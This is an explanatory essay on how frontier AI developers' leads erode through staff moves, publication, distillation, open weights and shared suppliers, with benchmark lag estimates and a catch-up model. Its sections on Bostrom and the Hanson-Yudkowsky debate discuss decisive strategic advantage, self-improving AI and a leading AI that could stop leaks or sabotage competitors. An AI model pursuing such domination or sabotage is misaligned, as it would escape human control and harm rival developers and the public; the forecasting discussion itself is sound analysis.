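# How leads in frontier AI erode: staff moves, publication, distillation, open weights and shared suppliers

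## What it means for one AI developer to lead

The frontier of artificial intelligence (AI) is the highest level of general capability that any developer has reached at a given time. A few companies work at or near it, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States and DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu AI in China. One of them leads when its best system can do things that no rival's system can yet do. A lead brings customers and investment, and if AI becomes powerful enough, it may also bring military and political power. Forecasters have therefore argued for years over whether one project would pull so far ahead that no rival could catch up.

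No developer has pulled far ahead yet. Rivals have mostly stayed within months of the leader, partly because a capability rarely stays with the developer that first builds it. Researchers change jobs, companies publish their methods, and competing firms buy chips from the same makers. A channel is any route by which a capability, or the means to build it, passes from one developer to another. What can pass through a channel depends on what goes into a model.

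### How developers build a frontier model

Most frontier systems are large language models, which are programs that take in text, and often images or sound, and produce text, computer code or commands to other software. Each is built around a neural network, a very long chain of arithmetic whose results depend on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. The developer sets the weights through training rather than by hand, and training requires compute, data and algorithms.

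Compute is the processing power, supplied by specialised chips in data centres, that a developer needs to run experiments, train models and serve them to users. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay by the research group Epoch AI, reports that AI companies use most of their compute on experiments rather than on final training runs. It also reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese firms MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Compute cannot leak in the way an idea can, because a rival has to buy chips, rent them through a cloud provider or smuggle them past export controls.

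Data means the text, code and images the model learns from, including examples and exercises that people write to train it. Data leaks only if somebody copies the files or sells the same collection to two customers. A rival can also make a substitute by collecting text that the leader's model generated.

Algorithms include the design of the network, the rule for adjusting its weights, and the method for splitting the work among thousands of chips. The best-known example is Google's Transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models. An algorithm may fit on a page, so one published paper or one employee's memory can be enough to pass it on. But making it work often takes tacit knowledge, which people use in practice but have not written down. It also takes compute to check that the method still works at large scale. According to Epoch AI, some innovations, including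 the Transformer, save proportionally more compute as training runs grow, so the same idea can be worth more to a richer company.

Training has two stages. In the first, initial training, the model processes an enormous body of text and repeatedly predicts the next word or fragment of a word. After each prediction, the training software adjusts the model's weights slightly to make the right answer more likely. This produces a raw model, which contains a great deal of knowledge but is awkward to use. If a rival learns the recipe for this stage, it must still pay for its own training run, but if it obtains the file of weights, it has the trained model and can run and modify it at once.

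Post-training then turns the raw model into a useful assistant or agent. The model imitates good examples, people or other models grade its answers, and it practises on tasks whose answers a computer can check, with the software reinforcing whatever led to success. Post-training is the stage most exposed to customers, because every answer a model gives reflects some of that training, and a rival can train on those answers. Epoch AI doubts, however, that such copying can account for all of a model's ability to reason across many kinds of task, which usually requires large-scale trial and error by the model itself. A rival would still have to build the practice tasks and the checking software.

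### Leads in time, leads in capability and decisive leads

A lead is the time, usually counted in months, that a rival needs to reach the leader's current capability. A capability gap is the difference between their capabilities on a single date, measured on a chosen scale. If the leader's capability at time *t* is *C*(*t*) and the rival follows the same path *L* months later, the gap is *C*(*t*) − *C*(*t* − *L*), which is roughly *L* multiplied by the leader's monthly rate of progress. If that rate doubles, the gap doubles, although the lead is still *L* months. If the leader's progress stalls, the gap shrinks even though the rival has not sped up.

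The definition also includes an implicit forecast. An observer can look up how long ago the leader was at the rival's current level, but has to predict how long the rival will take to reach the leader's current level. The two periods are equal only if the rival progresses at the same pace the leader did.

The value of a six-month lead depends on how fast the field is changing. If industrial pumps improve by 2 percent a year, a manufacturer six months ahead of its competitor makes pumps that are about 1 percent better. Few buyers will notice, and the competitor can cancel the advantage with a discount or a good sales team. In a field that changes completely within a year, a firm with the same lead is always half of that change ahead, provided the change is steady, and customers already regard its rival's product as out of date.

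Progress can be uneven, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) used an uneven case in *Superintelligence* to show how much a six-month lead can matter. In his example, an AI project takes one year to go from roughly human ability to strong superintelligence, meaning ability far beyond any human's. It takes nine months to reach what Bostrom calls the crossover, the point after which the system contributes more to its own improvement than people do, and three more months to reach strong superintelligence. A project with a six-month lead finishes in month twelve, while its follower, which started in month six, doesn't reach the crossover until month fifteen.

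The example assumes that nothing passes from the leader to the follower. Suppose instead that leaked methods let the follower cover the first stage in six months rather than nine. It would then reach the crossover in month twelve, just as the leader finished, and would still be three months short of superintelligence. To finish at the same time as the leader, it would have to reach superintelligence in half the time. Leaks that would help a follower a lot in a slow field may come too late in one where progress speeds up towards the end.

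A decisive lead is one large and lasting enough for its holder to settle the contest before rivals can respond. A firm may be far ahead and still lack the time to turn its advantage into factories, weapons or a captive market. Bostrom defines a "decisive strategic advantage" as one sufficient "to achieve complete world domination", but a company could win the market for programming software with a far smaller advantage.

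Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, gave rough figures for how large an advantage would have to be to meet Bostrom's standard. They appear in the comments on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book. Christiano estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would still have only a modest fraction of world output after a 10,000-fold rise in productivity, and would still be smaller than the world's militaries after a 1,000-fold rise. Another participant objected that a project need not outproduce everyone, because matching the relevant armies, or stealing, might be enough. Christiano thought it more likely that others would confiscate a dominant firm's assets by force. He did allow for one route, a sudden change in what counts as valuable. A company with 0.01 percent of the world's resources might find itself with 90 percent if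 AI research capacity abruptly became the most important resource.

### Who expected a runaway leader

Bostrom thought that whether one project finishes the transition from human-level to strongly superhuman AI before others begin it depends mainly on how long the transition takes. If it takes hours, days or weeks, the first project will almost certainly finish before the next one starts. If it takes many years or decades, several projects will probably go through it at the same time. If it takes a length of time between these, either could happen. Bostrom considered a fast or medium transition more likely than a slow one, but did not rule out a slow one.

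Bostrom argued that imitation works against the leader because followers can copy its advances, though a follower that falls too far behind may be unable to understand them. A leader with a big enough margin might also stop information leaks or sabotage its competitors. If the leader is itself an AI system, it has no disgruntled employees for competitors to hire away. Bostrom looked at six military and space technologies of the twentieth century, from the atomic bomb to missiles with several warheads, and found gaps of about 49, 36, 4, 1, 4 and 60 months between the first superpower to acquire each one and the second.

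Six years earlier, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had debated much the same question in a series of blog posts, later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). ("Foom" is their word for an AI that improves itself explosively.) Hanson estimated a less than 1 percent chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from almost powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, and he understood Yudkowsky's estimate to be over 10 percent.

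Hanson argued from how innovation usually works. In his account, the best competitor is only slightly better than the rest when firms need inputs from one another and so share in each other's gains, when information leaks out and others copy the best work, and when shared standards make the leaked information easier to use. The lead tends to be larger when a product's quality depends on a few crucial choices, or when laws stop competitors from sharing. Hanson thought that information had come to leak much more easily over history, and that this was why farming and industry had left less lopsided winners than earlier transitions such as the origin of life. He expected the same pattern in AI. New technologies start with many different designs and then settle on a standard, and "loners who start all over from scratch" rarely beat groups that pool their improvements. With many developers building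 on common designs and trading content, the whole sector might grow very fast without any one project getting far ahead.

Yudkowsky accepted Hanson's list of factors and suggested several more. One of the most important to him was how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further work. A group that makes only 1 percent of the progress it uses gains little from improving itself, because a 50 percent improvement in its own work adds only half a percent to its pace. An AI able to redesign itself would gain more, because most of its progress would come from its own work. He also didn't expect much trade between AIs. The systems of 2008 had such different designs that transferring learned knowledge between them was harder than learning it again, and a system could change its own code far more easily than sell the change to a differently built one.

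Yudkowsky thought that whether a head start is enough to take over the world depends on the technology. In one thought experiment, a hundred groups race to build self-replicating machines and one succeeds a week early. He pointed out that this lead might not be enough, because replicators are not yet weapons and the other groups would by then have machines able to copy most of themselves. He saw more danger once the technology could do research. If digital copies of human minds ran at ten thousand times human speed, a lead of fifty minutes would amount to about a year of work. He called the scenario unrealistic but used it to argue that a close race is less likely to stay close as a technology absorbs more of its own supply chain.

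By the end of their debate, Hanson thought they mainly disagreed about whether AI advances through a few deep insights into design or through the slow accumulation of content. He argued that even twenty insights, each doubling a system's power, would multiply it only about a millionfold, which he considered nowhere near enough for one project to take over. Yudkowsky held that intelligence was mostly design, and design mostly deep insight. He also argued that an intelligence explosion could take two years and still be enough. Hanson answered that if the AI became visible after one year, the world would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky replied that keeping a secret for two years is difficult but "hardly unheard-of".

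Later writers have continued both lines of argument. AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* argues that a decisive lead is possible even when progress is gradual, but concedes that throughout the Industrial Revolution there were several leading nations that kept one another in check. Situational Awareness' *The Free World Must Prevail*, an essay on the rivalry with China, assumes that superintelligence will bring "a decisive economic and military advantage".

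### What passes between developers

Hanson's "info leaks" covered three things that move at different speeds and that a developer would have to guard in different ways. The first is the content of a technique, in enough detail that a competent team could repeat it. The second is the bare knowledge that something works. The third is the inputs that let a rival build it, such as chips, data, software or a ready-made model.

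OpenAI's o1, the first of the "reasoning" models that work through a problem at length before answering, shows the difference between knowing how to do something and knowing that it can be done. OpenAI kept most of the training method to itself, but anyone who saw the product knew that such training worked. Epoch AI reports that several other companies followed within months, in some cases with several times less training compute. The essay calls these "four minute mile" effects, after the running record that others soon matched once one man had broken it. Similarly, a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Bostrom had noted the same effect in arms races, where a demonstration encourages rivals to try and the fear of falling behind makes them try harder.

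The knowledge that a capability is possible is the hardest part of a lead to contain, since a company can hardly sell a product and hide that it works. It is also the least sufficient for catching up, because a rival must still find a method and the inputs. Even a rival that learned the full method on release day would need a new training run. Epoch AI supposes this might take three months, during which the leader would keep advancing.

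Six channels carry these things between developers:

- **People:** researchers who change employers take techniques with them, including the tacit part.
- **Papers:** articles and technical reports give the content of a technique to everyone at once.
- **Independent discovery:** a rival reaches the same technique without learning its content from the first developer, though it may know that the thing can be done.
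- **Training on a rival's outputs:** the student model picks up behaviour from the teacher's answers without access to the teacher's weights.
- **Released weights:** a developer lets anyone download a finished model.
- **Common suppliers:** the same firms sell chips, cloud services, software and data to competing developers.

Most of these channels also help the leader. Leading companies read the academic literature, hire from smaller competitors, and can study any model whose weights a rival has released. A channel therefore narrows a lead only as far as it helps the follower more than the leader. As Epoch AI observes, if a new technique makes both equally efficient, a company with a tenth of the leader's compute still has a tenth of it afterwards.

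## How far behind rivals are, and why a gap can stay constant

Most published estimates of how far behind a developer is take its best model's score on a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) and measure how much earlier the leader first reached that score. Changing only the benchmark can change the estimated gap from two months to eight.

### The leading closed developers

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores from many benchmarks into one number, on a scale that sets Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 points and OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. In Epoch's scores up to mid-August 2026, Anthropic led with 162.5 points to OpenAI's 161.7, but their order is uncertain because the margin of error is about three points either way.

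The other American companies with closed-weight models were further behind. Google's best model scored 157.1, xAI's 156.2 and Meta's 155.2, levels the frontier had reached five or six months earlier, in February or March. Google's model was from its smaller Flash line, and the newest model in its larger Pro line dated from February, so release dates may explain part of Google's lag. Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026), which used a different index, put the best models of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic within three points of one another in April 2026.

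The top model changes often. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* cites Epoch researcher Jaeho Lee, who counted 17 times that the lead on the ECI passed to a new model after Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024. The median model stayed on top for about seven weeks. These figures overstate turnover among companies, since a developer often replaces its own model. OpenAI built ten of the thirteen models that set a record between September 2024 and June 2026.

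### Open-weight and Chinese models

The newest figure for open-weight models is from 3 December 2026. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) used another Artificial Analysis index and counted only publicly available models. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro had the highest open-weight score, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

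Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November, and the other 29 days of the gap had passed since then. Such a gap grows by a day every day until the follower releases something better, so the average gap over time is larger than the gap measured on release days. Raschka's release-day lags show no steady trend: 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 in 2025 and 95 for Kimi K3 in 2026.

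Epoch AI found an average lag of four months, or 8 points, on the ECI in the first five months of 2026. Its October 2025 finding was three months, or about 7 points. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) gives a lag of 4.4 months, based on the length of task a model can complete half the time, where length is how long the task takes a human.

Comparing the United States with China is largely the same as comparing closed models with open ones, because nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight. Epoch AI measured the gap for every day from 2023 to late 2025, treating scores within a point of each other as equal. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14, and every model at the frontier was American. In Epoch's later scores, Kimi K3 reached a level in July 2026 that the frontier had reached in March, a little over four months earlier.

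Stanford University's AI Index 2026, an annual survey of the field, puts China closer. According to the technology site Tech Jack Solutions, the survey found that the gap has "effectively closed" on benchmarks and that models have traded places at the top. In Epoch's index, no Chinese model has ranked first. Even where scores are nearly level, a follower can need months to make up a few points.

Governments and developers watch cyberattack skills closely because users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that the best open-weight model in October 2026, Zhipu AI's GLM-5.3, scored about as well as the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. In July, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had estimated the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025, in *How Far Behind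 the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* By December, it judged that the gap had "broadly held". AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that the Moonshot model did about as well on three simulated networks as an Anthropic model from June.

### Why the figures differ

Four measurements put Zhipu AI's June 2026 model, GLM-5.2, between three and seven months behind the frontier. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, by yaroslavvb, gives the shortest lag, using Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index. A look-back through Epoch's scores gives the longest. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) produced another estimate from its own tests.

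| Measurement | Closed model at a similar level | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| yaroslavvb, Intelligence Index | GPT-5.4, March 2026 | 3.4 |
| CAISI, cyberattack tests | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4.3 |
| CAISI, overall | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 6.1 |
| Epoch AI, ECI | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 6.9 |

Estimates differ even more for DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026. It was 2.2 months behind by yaroslavvb's count, the smallest gap on that record, and 8.5 months behind on the ECI. Evaluators also disagree on whether open-weight models are relatively good at hacking. CAISI found GLM-5.2 closer to the frontier in hacking than overall, whereas Epoch estimates a longer lag for cyberattack skills than for general capabilities.

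Benchmarks also go out of date, which can make a rival seem to have caught up when it hasn't. In December 2024, DeepSeek-V3 averaged 94.1 on four tests used by SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI research firm, close to the 95.5 of OpenAI's GPT-4o. But OpenAI released the full version of o1 the same month, and o1 was almost ten points ahead of DeepSeek-V3 on the ECI.

A developer can also choose flattering benchmarks, or train its model on tasks that resemble them. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 beat OpenAI's week-old GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published. On the ECI, however, it was almost four points behind. Private benchmarks partly guard against this problem because developers cannot see the questions. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found open models eight to ten months behind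 on the private ones and four to six on the public ones. This is evidence that developers tuned open models to the public benchmarks, though the private ones may have covered skills at which open models were weaker. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an unusual test, on reasoning from photographs of half-built furniture, where the lag was about seven months.

The leaders may also have better models than the ones they sell. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, which could build complete cyberattacks by itself, only to selected defenders. That model is not among the record-setting models on the ECI. About five months after Anthropic announced it, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that GLM-5.3 had a similar ability. Fasano, Fleischer and their colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with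 GLM-5.3's developer, Zhipu AI.

If a leader waits *d*<sub>L</sub> months between finishing a model and releasing it, and the follower waits *d*<sub>F</sub>, the true lag is the measured lag plus *d*<sub>L</sub> − *d*<sub>F</sub>. Delaying releases therefore hides part of a lead only when the leader delays longer than the follower, and outsiders rarely know how long either one waits.

### A catch-up equation

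The gap has fluctuated but has not kept growing. In *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, Dborin found the average lag across 18 benchmarks flat at just under five months, although the gap in coding had shrunk and most others had grown. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert describes open models as in "perpetual catch-up" in his newsletter, Interconnects. In a passage that 4o4 AI quotes, he finds it "surprising" that the closed companies' greater compute did not widen their margin from mid-2025 onwards.

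The economists Richard Nelson and Edmund Phelps published a model in 1966 that helps explain how a gap can persist without growing. They assumed that a follower adopts the best available technology faster the further behind it is. A variant for AI also lets the follower make progress of its own. Let *G* be the gap in points, and let *a*<sub>L</sub> and *a*<sub>F</sub> be the points a year that the leader and the follower would gain by their own work. The catch-up rate, *φ*, is the fraction of the remaining gap that the follower closes per year by learning from the leader. Then

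d*G*/d*t* = *a*<sub>L</sub> − *a*<sub>F</sub> − *φG*

The leader's faster work widens the gap at a steady rate. The follower narrows it by learning from the leader, and does so faster when the gap is large because there is more to learn. The two effects cancel when the gap reaches (*a*<sub>L</sub> − *a*<sub>F</sub>)/*φ*, and a gap of any other size moves towards that level.

Suppose the leader gains 14 ECI points a year, as the frontier has, and the follower would gain 7 on its own. Suppose also that *φ* is 2 per year, so the follower's learning closes about a sixth of the remaining gap each month. The 7 and the 2 are illustrative, not measured. The gap then settles at (14 − 7)/2 = 3.5 points, which the frontier covers in three months. Once it settles, the follower also gains 14 points a year, half from its own work and half from learning. If *φ* then fell to zero, the gap would widen by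 7 points a year. Two years later it would be 17.5 points, or 15 months.

Dividing the settled gap by the leader's pace gives the lead in years, (1 − *a*<sub>F</sub>/*a*<sub>L</sub>)/*φ*. The lead therefore stays at three months even if both developers double their own pace. This may be why lags in months did not shrink or grow in step with the frontier's pace, which nearly doubled in April 2024 according to Epoch AI. The longest possible lead is 1/*φ* years, or six months in this example, which is how far behind a follower would settle if it could make no progress by itself.

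In real data, a gap in points converts less neatly into months. Epoch's average gap for early 2026 is 8 points, or four months, but at its long-run average of 14 points a year the frontier would need almost seven months to gain 8 points. Scores rise in jumps as new models are released, and the frontier moved faster than average in those months.

### What a constant gap can and cannot reveal

A gap can stay constant with heavy leakage or with none. Without leakage, it stays at its starting size if both developers progress equally fast by their own work. Many combinations of independent progress and leakage can produce the same gap. A follower that could gain nothing alone but had a catch-up rate of 4 would settle 3.5 points behind. So would one that could gain 13 points a year alone and had a catch-up rate of about 0.3, though it would depend far less on what it learned from the leader.

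Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that the gap between American and Chinese models has stayed similar because the gap in compute has not changed much. Tang Jie, the head of Zhipu AI, has suggested that the capability gap may instead be widening.

A sudden jump by the leader can help distinguish between the explanations. With a catch-up rate of 2, half of any extra gap would disappear in about four months, but with equal rates and no leakage the extra gap would remain. OpenAI's first reasoning models were such a jump. In Epoch's scores, the best Chinese model was less than five points behind the frontier in early September 2024 and almost 14 behind in mid-December, after the release of the full o1. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, and the gap fell to three points.

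It is hard to explain how DeepSeek caught up so quickly if both companies were progressing at the same rate and nothing leaked between them. But the episode does not show how much DeepSeek learned from OpenAI. DeepSeek may already have been working on the same idea, and seeing o1 succeed may have been enough to make it commit more resources.

The equation also assumes that learning takes effect immediately and that *φ* never changes. But a follower has to train a new model before what it has learned shows up in a score, so the gap moves in steps. And *φ* can change if the follower copies the easy parts quickly and then slows down, or if the leader restricts access. Finally, the equation includes only two developers, whereas real followers also learn from one another, and the leader learns from them.

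Its most important omission may be the use of AI in AI research. Epoch AI expects leading companies to gain from running more copies of the best systems on their own research, although in April 2026 it thought the effect was "maybe noticeable but not game-changing". If each point of gap adds *β* points a year to the leader's advantage, the gap would settle at (*a*<sub>L</sub> − *a*<sub>F</sub>)/(*φ* − *β*). With *β* at 1, the 3.5 points of the example become 7. If *β* reaches 2, learning no longer offsets the leader's growing advantage and the gap never settles.

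## Researchers who change employers

Developers learn from rivals partly by hiring their staff. In the catch-up equation, this raises the rate at which a follower closes the gap, because researchers bring experience that their former employer paid for. Much of that experience isn't in any paper or product an outsider could study.

### What a researcher carries

An engineer who has trained several large models may notice within hours that a new training run is going wrong, and have a good idea which of a dozen possible causes to check first. The engineer could write down some of this tacit knowledge but seldom has a reason to, and a reader would still need practice to use it. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) lists what the most sought-after researchers offer beyond the contents of papers or code: judgment about which ideas to pursue, experience of running enormous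 experiments, and the ability to recruit other scientists. Judgment is valuable because many changes that improve a small model do nothing for a large one, and a developer usually has to pay for a large test to find out which ones still help.

Researchers who copy files or code give their new employer an exact version that it can use at once, but copying often leaves a trace. Nobody can memorise a model's weights or all the software that splits its training among thousands of chips, so an employer that relies on a new hire's memory has to write its own version of the software and pay for its own training run. A company can't make departing employees forget what they know, but in some places it can delay their next job or sue over trade secrets.

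Researchers also remember what failed. Papers mostly report successes, so a rival that reads everything the leader publishes may still repeat experiments the leader has abandoned. Suppose a developer has 20 plausible ways to solve a training problem, only one of them works at large scale, and each test costs $5 million in compute and takes two weeks. Testing them one at a time in random order would take (20 + 1)/2 = 10.5 tests on average, or $52.5 million and 21 weeks. If a new hire recalls before testing starts that 12 of the ideas failed at a previous employer, eight remain and the average falls to 4.5 tests, or $22.5 million and nine weeks. The new hire would save the developer an average of $30 million and 12 weeks without revealing a method that works.

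The actual savings could be much smaller. The developer might have skipped some of the bad ideas anyway, and an idea that failed in one company's set-up may work in another's, in which case the warning does harm. Still, experiments take up most of AI companies' compute, so a list of failures saves money on their largest use of it.

A researcher's knowledge also goes out of date. Someone who left the leader in January has not seen what it discovered in February. A follower that relied on hiring alone would at best reach the point where the leader stood when the researcher left.

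### Founders, returners and defectors

Nobody has a reliable count of moves between frontier developers, because press tallies include only the people reporters noticed. In the best-known cases, whole groups left to start a new company. Dario Amodei, formerly OpenAI's vice president of research, founded Anthropic in 2021 with his sister Daniela and other former OpenAI staff. In 2024, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook OpenAI's GPT-4. Elon Musk started xAI in 2023 with researchers from DeepMind, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, and xAI's models now score close to the leaders'. Both companies also raised billions of dollars for compute, so the founders' knowledge only partly explains how they caught up.

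Some founders return to the company they left. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, started Thinking Machines Lab with several former colleagues. One of them, Barret Zoph, returned to OpenAI in early 2026 and had left again by June, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Defections from Google DeepMind prompt questions about Alphabet’s efforts*. OpenAI had put Zoph in charge of sales to businesses, so he may have brought back little research knowledge. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* counts Lilian Weng as the fourth co-founder to leave Thinking Machines within a year. It cites a report that Weng was rejoining OpenAI to work on AI systems that help to improve their successors.

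Google lost two of its most prominent researchers within days of each other in June 2026. Noam Shazeer, a co-author of the Transformer paper and co-lead of Google's Gemini models, left for OpenAI. Less than two years earlier, Google had reportedly paid $2.7 billion to bring Shazeer and a team back from the start-up Character.AI (Reuters, *Google Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer to join IPO-bound OpenAI*, 2026). That sum also covered a licence to the start-up's technology, so it is a poor guide to the value of one person's knowledge. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, left for Anthropic. Two more AlphaFold researchers, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, soon followed (Nolan, *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, 2026).

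By August, Google's Gemini 3.5 Pro was months behind schedule, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026). Google's difficulties may have led to the departures of Shazeer and Jumper, rather than the reverse. Its models had already dropped out of the top five on various leaderboards by the time the two left, and Kahn, who had interviewed Jumper several times, doubted that he would go unless the scientific opportunity at Anthropic was better. The departures also didn't stop Google for long, as it was releasing Gemini 4 models at an increasing pace in November.

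### What Meta's hiring drive bought

Meta is a useful test of what new people can add, because it already had plenty of money and chips when it started hiring. Its Llama 4 models, released in April 2025, were well behind the frontier. That summer Meta put Alexandr Wang, the head of the data company Scale AI, in charge of a new research unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs, and began recruiting from rivals. Meta spent billions of dollars to staff and equip the unit, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*.

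The unit's first model, Muse Spark, came out in April 2026, less than a year after the hiring began. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark* (2026) reports that it scored 52 on the company's Intelligence Index, behind only the best models of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Llama 4 Maverick had scored 18 at its launch. The 34-point gap overstates the recruits' contribution, because Maverick was not a reasoning model and most leading developers had learned to train those by the time Muse Spark appeared. Muse Spark was also less impressive at agentic work (long tasks carried out with software tools).

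Meta kept gaining. On a revised index, Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.2* (2026) gave Meta's April model 43, its July model 51 and its August model 54, when the top model had 61. In September, Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3* (2026) gave Meta's newest public model 61, level with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and xAI's Grok 4.6. A version in limited preview scored 62, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 led with 66. About fourteen months after the hiring drive began, Meta had joined the leading group but was not first. In mid-August, before the September release, the ECI still had Meta five or six months behind.

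It is unclear how much of Meta's recovery the recruits caused. Compute alone had not been enough, since Meta already owned one of the world's largest collections of AI chips when it released Llama 4. But Meta was also adding compute while it changed its staff. It reported capital spending of about $72 billion in 2025, much of it for data centres and servers, though these also run its social networks and advertising. It also reorganised its AI research, and could read the methods that other developers had published in the meantime. Several prized recruits soon left, some of them for OpenAI, and Meta's scores continued to rise. They may have already passed on what they knew, or their colleagues and the chips may have mattered more. The case is good evidence that a rich company can buy its way from far behind to near the front in about a year, but it is a poor guide to how much of the money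 should go on people.

### How DeepSeek managed without one

DeepSeek came within three ECI points of the frontier in January 2025 with a team trained largely in China. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025), a study for Stanford's Hoover Institution, traced the careers of the people behind DeepSeek's first five papers using OpenAlex, a public catalogue of research publications that records authors' institutions. Of the 201 authors with recorded affiliations, 111 had studied and worked only at Chinese institutions. Forty-nine had held an American affiliation at some point, 31 of them for just one year.

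A June 2026 update from the Hoover Institution covers seven papers and 356 authors. Of the 271 authors with known affiliations, 145 had purely Chinese careers, a share that had barely changed. But only ten of the 31 people who worked on all seven papers had such careers. This core team is probably a better guide to who designed the models, because the longer author lists include data annotators and business staff.

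Some of the foreign links are probably mistakes. Zegart and Johnston list Boston Children's Hospital and the drug company Otsuka among the researchers' current American affiliations, and both are unlikely employers for people who build language models. OpenAlex may have confused authors who share a name. Most of the real links are to universities and research institutes. A researcher can get excellent training and useful contacts from a year at an American university, but would not learn there how OpenAI trained o1.

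DeepSeek therefore shows that a follower can get close without hiring many of the leader's staff, provided it has able researchers of its own and can learn or discover the methods in other ways. China has a growing supply of such researchers. The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds* reports figures from the think tank Carnegie China showing that the share of leading AI researchers working in China rose from 27.1 percent in 2022 to 40.6 percent in 2025, while the share working in the United States fell from 46.4 percent to 34.2 percent.

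Chinese developers also hire from one another. *字节腾讯阿里AI人才大迁徙* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet Tech星球, reports that Tencent recruited Xiao Xuefeng, who had led a visual AI platform team at ByteDance, and Zhang Chi, a specialist in training infrastructure. According to the article, such recruits filled gaps in Tencent's visual systems and in the engineering behind training. Such moves can spread a technique developed at one Chinese company to others, even without recruits from California.

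### Elite AI staff and company performance

Case studies cannot separate the effect of new staff from everything else that changed at the same time. Economists have tried to do so with data on many firms. Baviskar, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Elite Talent and Firm Productivity in the Age of AI*, identified about 2,000 leading AI scientists by their citation records and then traced some 22,000 of their former doctoral students and postdocs in the United States. They matched these people to the listed American companies that hired them. For each company and year, they estimated an equation of the form

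log *Y* = *α* log *K* + *γ* log *L* + *δ* log *T* + other terms

where *Y* is value added (sales minus the cost of inputs), *K* is capital, *L* is the number of employees and *T* is the total number of these elite graduates the company has hired so far. The other terms account for research spending, for lasting differences between companies and industries, and for changes that affect every company in a given year. The coefficient *δ* measures how much more a company produces when it has more elite graduates but the same capital and staff.

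Their estimates of *δ* range from 0.062 to 0.13. Doubling the number of elite graduates is associated with multiplying value added by 2<sup>*δ*</sup>, an increase of about 4 to 9 percent. The paper gives 6.2 to 13 percent because it converts *δ* directly to a percentage. The association was still there one and two years after the hiring.

The link between elite hiring and company performance may not be causal. A company may hire elite graduates because it expects to grow, and good managers may both attract talent and raise productivity. Baviskar and colleagues compared companies before and after their first AI patent, not their first elite hire, using similar companies as controls. They also cite earlier research by Babina and colleagues that linked hiring AI workers to higher output but found no significant effect on productivity.

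The results apply only loosely to frontier developers. The data exclude private companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, and most of the firms covered use AI to make or sell something else. The study supports the general idea that people bring useful knowledge into companies, but a gain of 4 to 9 percent in value added can't be converted into months of lead.

### Moves in both directions

Hiring can narrow the gap between the leader and its followers even though researchers move in both directions. This is partly because knowledge, unlike a chip, can be taken to a new employer while former colleagues still have it. If two companies swap researchers, both learn something, and the company with more to learn usually gains more.

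Suppose the leader knows 40 useful methods that the follower lacks, and the follower knows 10 that the leader lacks. Each researcher who moves brings a tenth of the methods that only the old employer knew. After a one-for-one swap, the follower has gained four methods and the leader one, so the leader's net advantage has fallen from 30 methods to 27. To keep it at 30, the leader would have to hire four of the follower's researchers, each with different knowledge, for every one it lost.

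The leader may well manage that. Zeki Data, a firm that tracks technical staff, used public information on 20,900 people at ten companies to compare arrivals with departures. Nolan reports that Anthropic gained 22 researchers and engineers in 2025 for each one who left, compared with 5.7 at OpenAI and 3 at Meta. Google DeepMind's ratio fell from about 12 in the spring of 2023 to about 2 in the third quarter of 2026. These ratios include people hired from universities and from companies outside the frontier, and any fast-growing company will have a high one. Zeki's figures on where people went are more informative. Of those who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25 percent went to Anthropic, 21 percent to Meta and 14 percent to OpenAI. Anthropic led the ECI at the time, so the largest of these groups went to the leader.

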